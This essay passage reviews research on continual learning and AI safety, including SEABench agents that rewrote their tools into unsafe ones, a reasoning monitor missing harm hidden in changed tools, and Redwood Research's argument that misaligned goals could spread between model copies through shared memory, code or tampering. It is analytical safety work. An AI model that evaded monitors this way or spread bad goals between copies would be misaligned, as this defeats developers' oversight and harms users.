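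*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning causes such failures by comparing each learning agent with an otherwise identical agent that could not learn. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar and finances. The learning agents first did ordinary tasks, during which they could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. One, for example, made a tool that removed private details only when asked. The researchers then switched learning off and gave both kinds of agent new tasks.

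| | Learning agents | Twins without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks in the final tests | 340 of 720 | 257 of 720 |
| Unsafe results in the final tests | 316 of 720 | 0 of 720 |
| Unsafe results across all the tasks tried | 1,105 of 3,435 | 833 of 3,435 |

The second row looks alarming partly because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the learning agent failed and its twin did not. The last row, 32% against 24%, is a fairer comparison, but it also comes from a search for failures, so it doesn't show how often they would occur in normal use.

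The experiment also provides evidence on whether monitoring is enough. A monitor that read one model's reasoning stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped only 54.8% of harmful outputs from agents that had changed their tools, where the reasoning could look harmless while the tool did the damage.

New beliefs can change behaviour that developers may not think to test. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes adapters that gave models either negative or positive beliefs. Models with certain negative beliefs were 9.2 to 13.9 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong than models with the corresponding positive beliefs. All the models still refused 94–100% of harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone would have missed this difference. The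 beliefs also persisted when the models changed from the role used in training to that of an ordinary assistant.

Conversation alone can also change a model's stated beliefs and behavior. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and models' tool choices changed to match their new beliefs. Starting a new session clears the shift unless the system stores what it learned or trains on the conversation.

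### Misbehaviour that spreads between copies

Testing copies separately can't show whether they would influence each other. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the spread of bad goals between copies is the most plausible way for models to start working consistently against their developers in the near future. A bad goal might appear only in rare situations, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task, so tests before release would miss it. One affected copy could then pass it on through shared code, memory files or the internet, or by tampering with the software that runs the others.

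The best-known example is xAI's Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research thinks this trait spread through the internet, so no weight update was necessary. It thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to spread traits deliberately, because they were unreliable, poor at hiding their actions and bad at long-term planning, but it expected these barriers to weaken soon.

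Redwood Research reviewed safety reports from five companies, and only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed the spread of misalignment during deployment. Redwood Research wants such reports to treat this spread as a separate risk and to assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its use.

Continual learning would give bad lessons a more direct route between copies of a model. If all copies share one set of weights, a single bad lesson can reach every user with the next update. Keeping the copies separate prevents this but leaves many more models to test. Researchers could measure the risk by running a simulation in which ten copies share a memory, planting a harmless but recognisable habit in one copy, and counting how many others pick it up.

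### Readable notes or changed weights

Many of these problems would be easier to manage if systems stored what they learned as text notes. An operator could read and search the notes, see exactly what changed, and delete them all to get the tested model back. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning is much riskier when it is hard to read and can take a model arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, leading models took unsafe actions in many cases when they had stored experience, but never without it.

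Many facts are also better stored as text than in the weights. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) recommends looking up facts in documents when the facts change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed. In its experiments, writing new facts into the weights reduced the model's retention of other facts by 3–4 points. The paper considers that loss worth accepting mainly for stable facts that the model needs constantly.

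However, notes are safer only if somebody checks them. All the failures in SEABench came from changes to files that a person could have read. It is also hard to judge how months of notes will interact. False documents can mislead a model just as false training data can. Text is also easier to copy than weights, so an agent could spread its learned habits by copying a few files, without stealing any weights.

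The main argument for changing the weights is that notes may not be enough for truly new knowledge. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares open-ended learning to human history since 30,000 BC, when people invented new fields and then built others on them. He doubts that language models can do this at all. If they can, he thinks they will have to update their weights, because a context window isn't enough for centuries of knowledge unlike anything in the training data.

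This is plausible for entire new sciences, but it rests on intuition rather than an experiment, and most products need far less. In the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, adding weight updates to an agent that could reread its earlier attempts helped only slightly. Changing the weights also doesn't guarantee understanding. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models twenty facts, one after another. Varied training examples helped the models use a new fact to answer unfamiliar questions, while strict repetition worked less well.

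So text seems the better default for facts and procedures, and weight updates should be reserved for skills that notes can't convey. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies may keep agents with unlimited weight updates mostly for internal use, on problems such as cancer research, and release tested snapshots to the public. Competition from open models could push companies to release the learning agents too. If the agents do stay internal, weight debuggers will be needed most inside the companies, where outside researchers have the least access.
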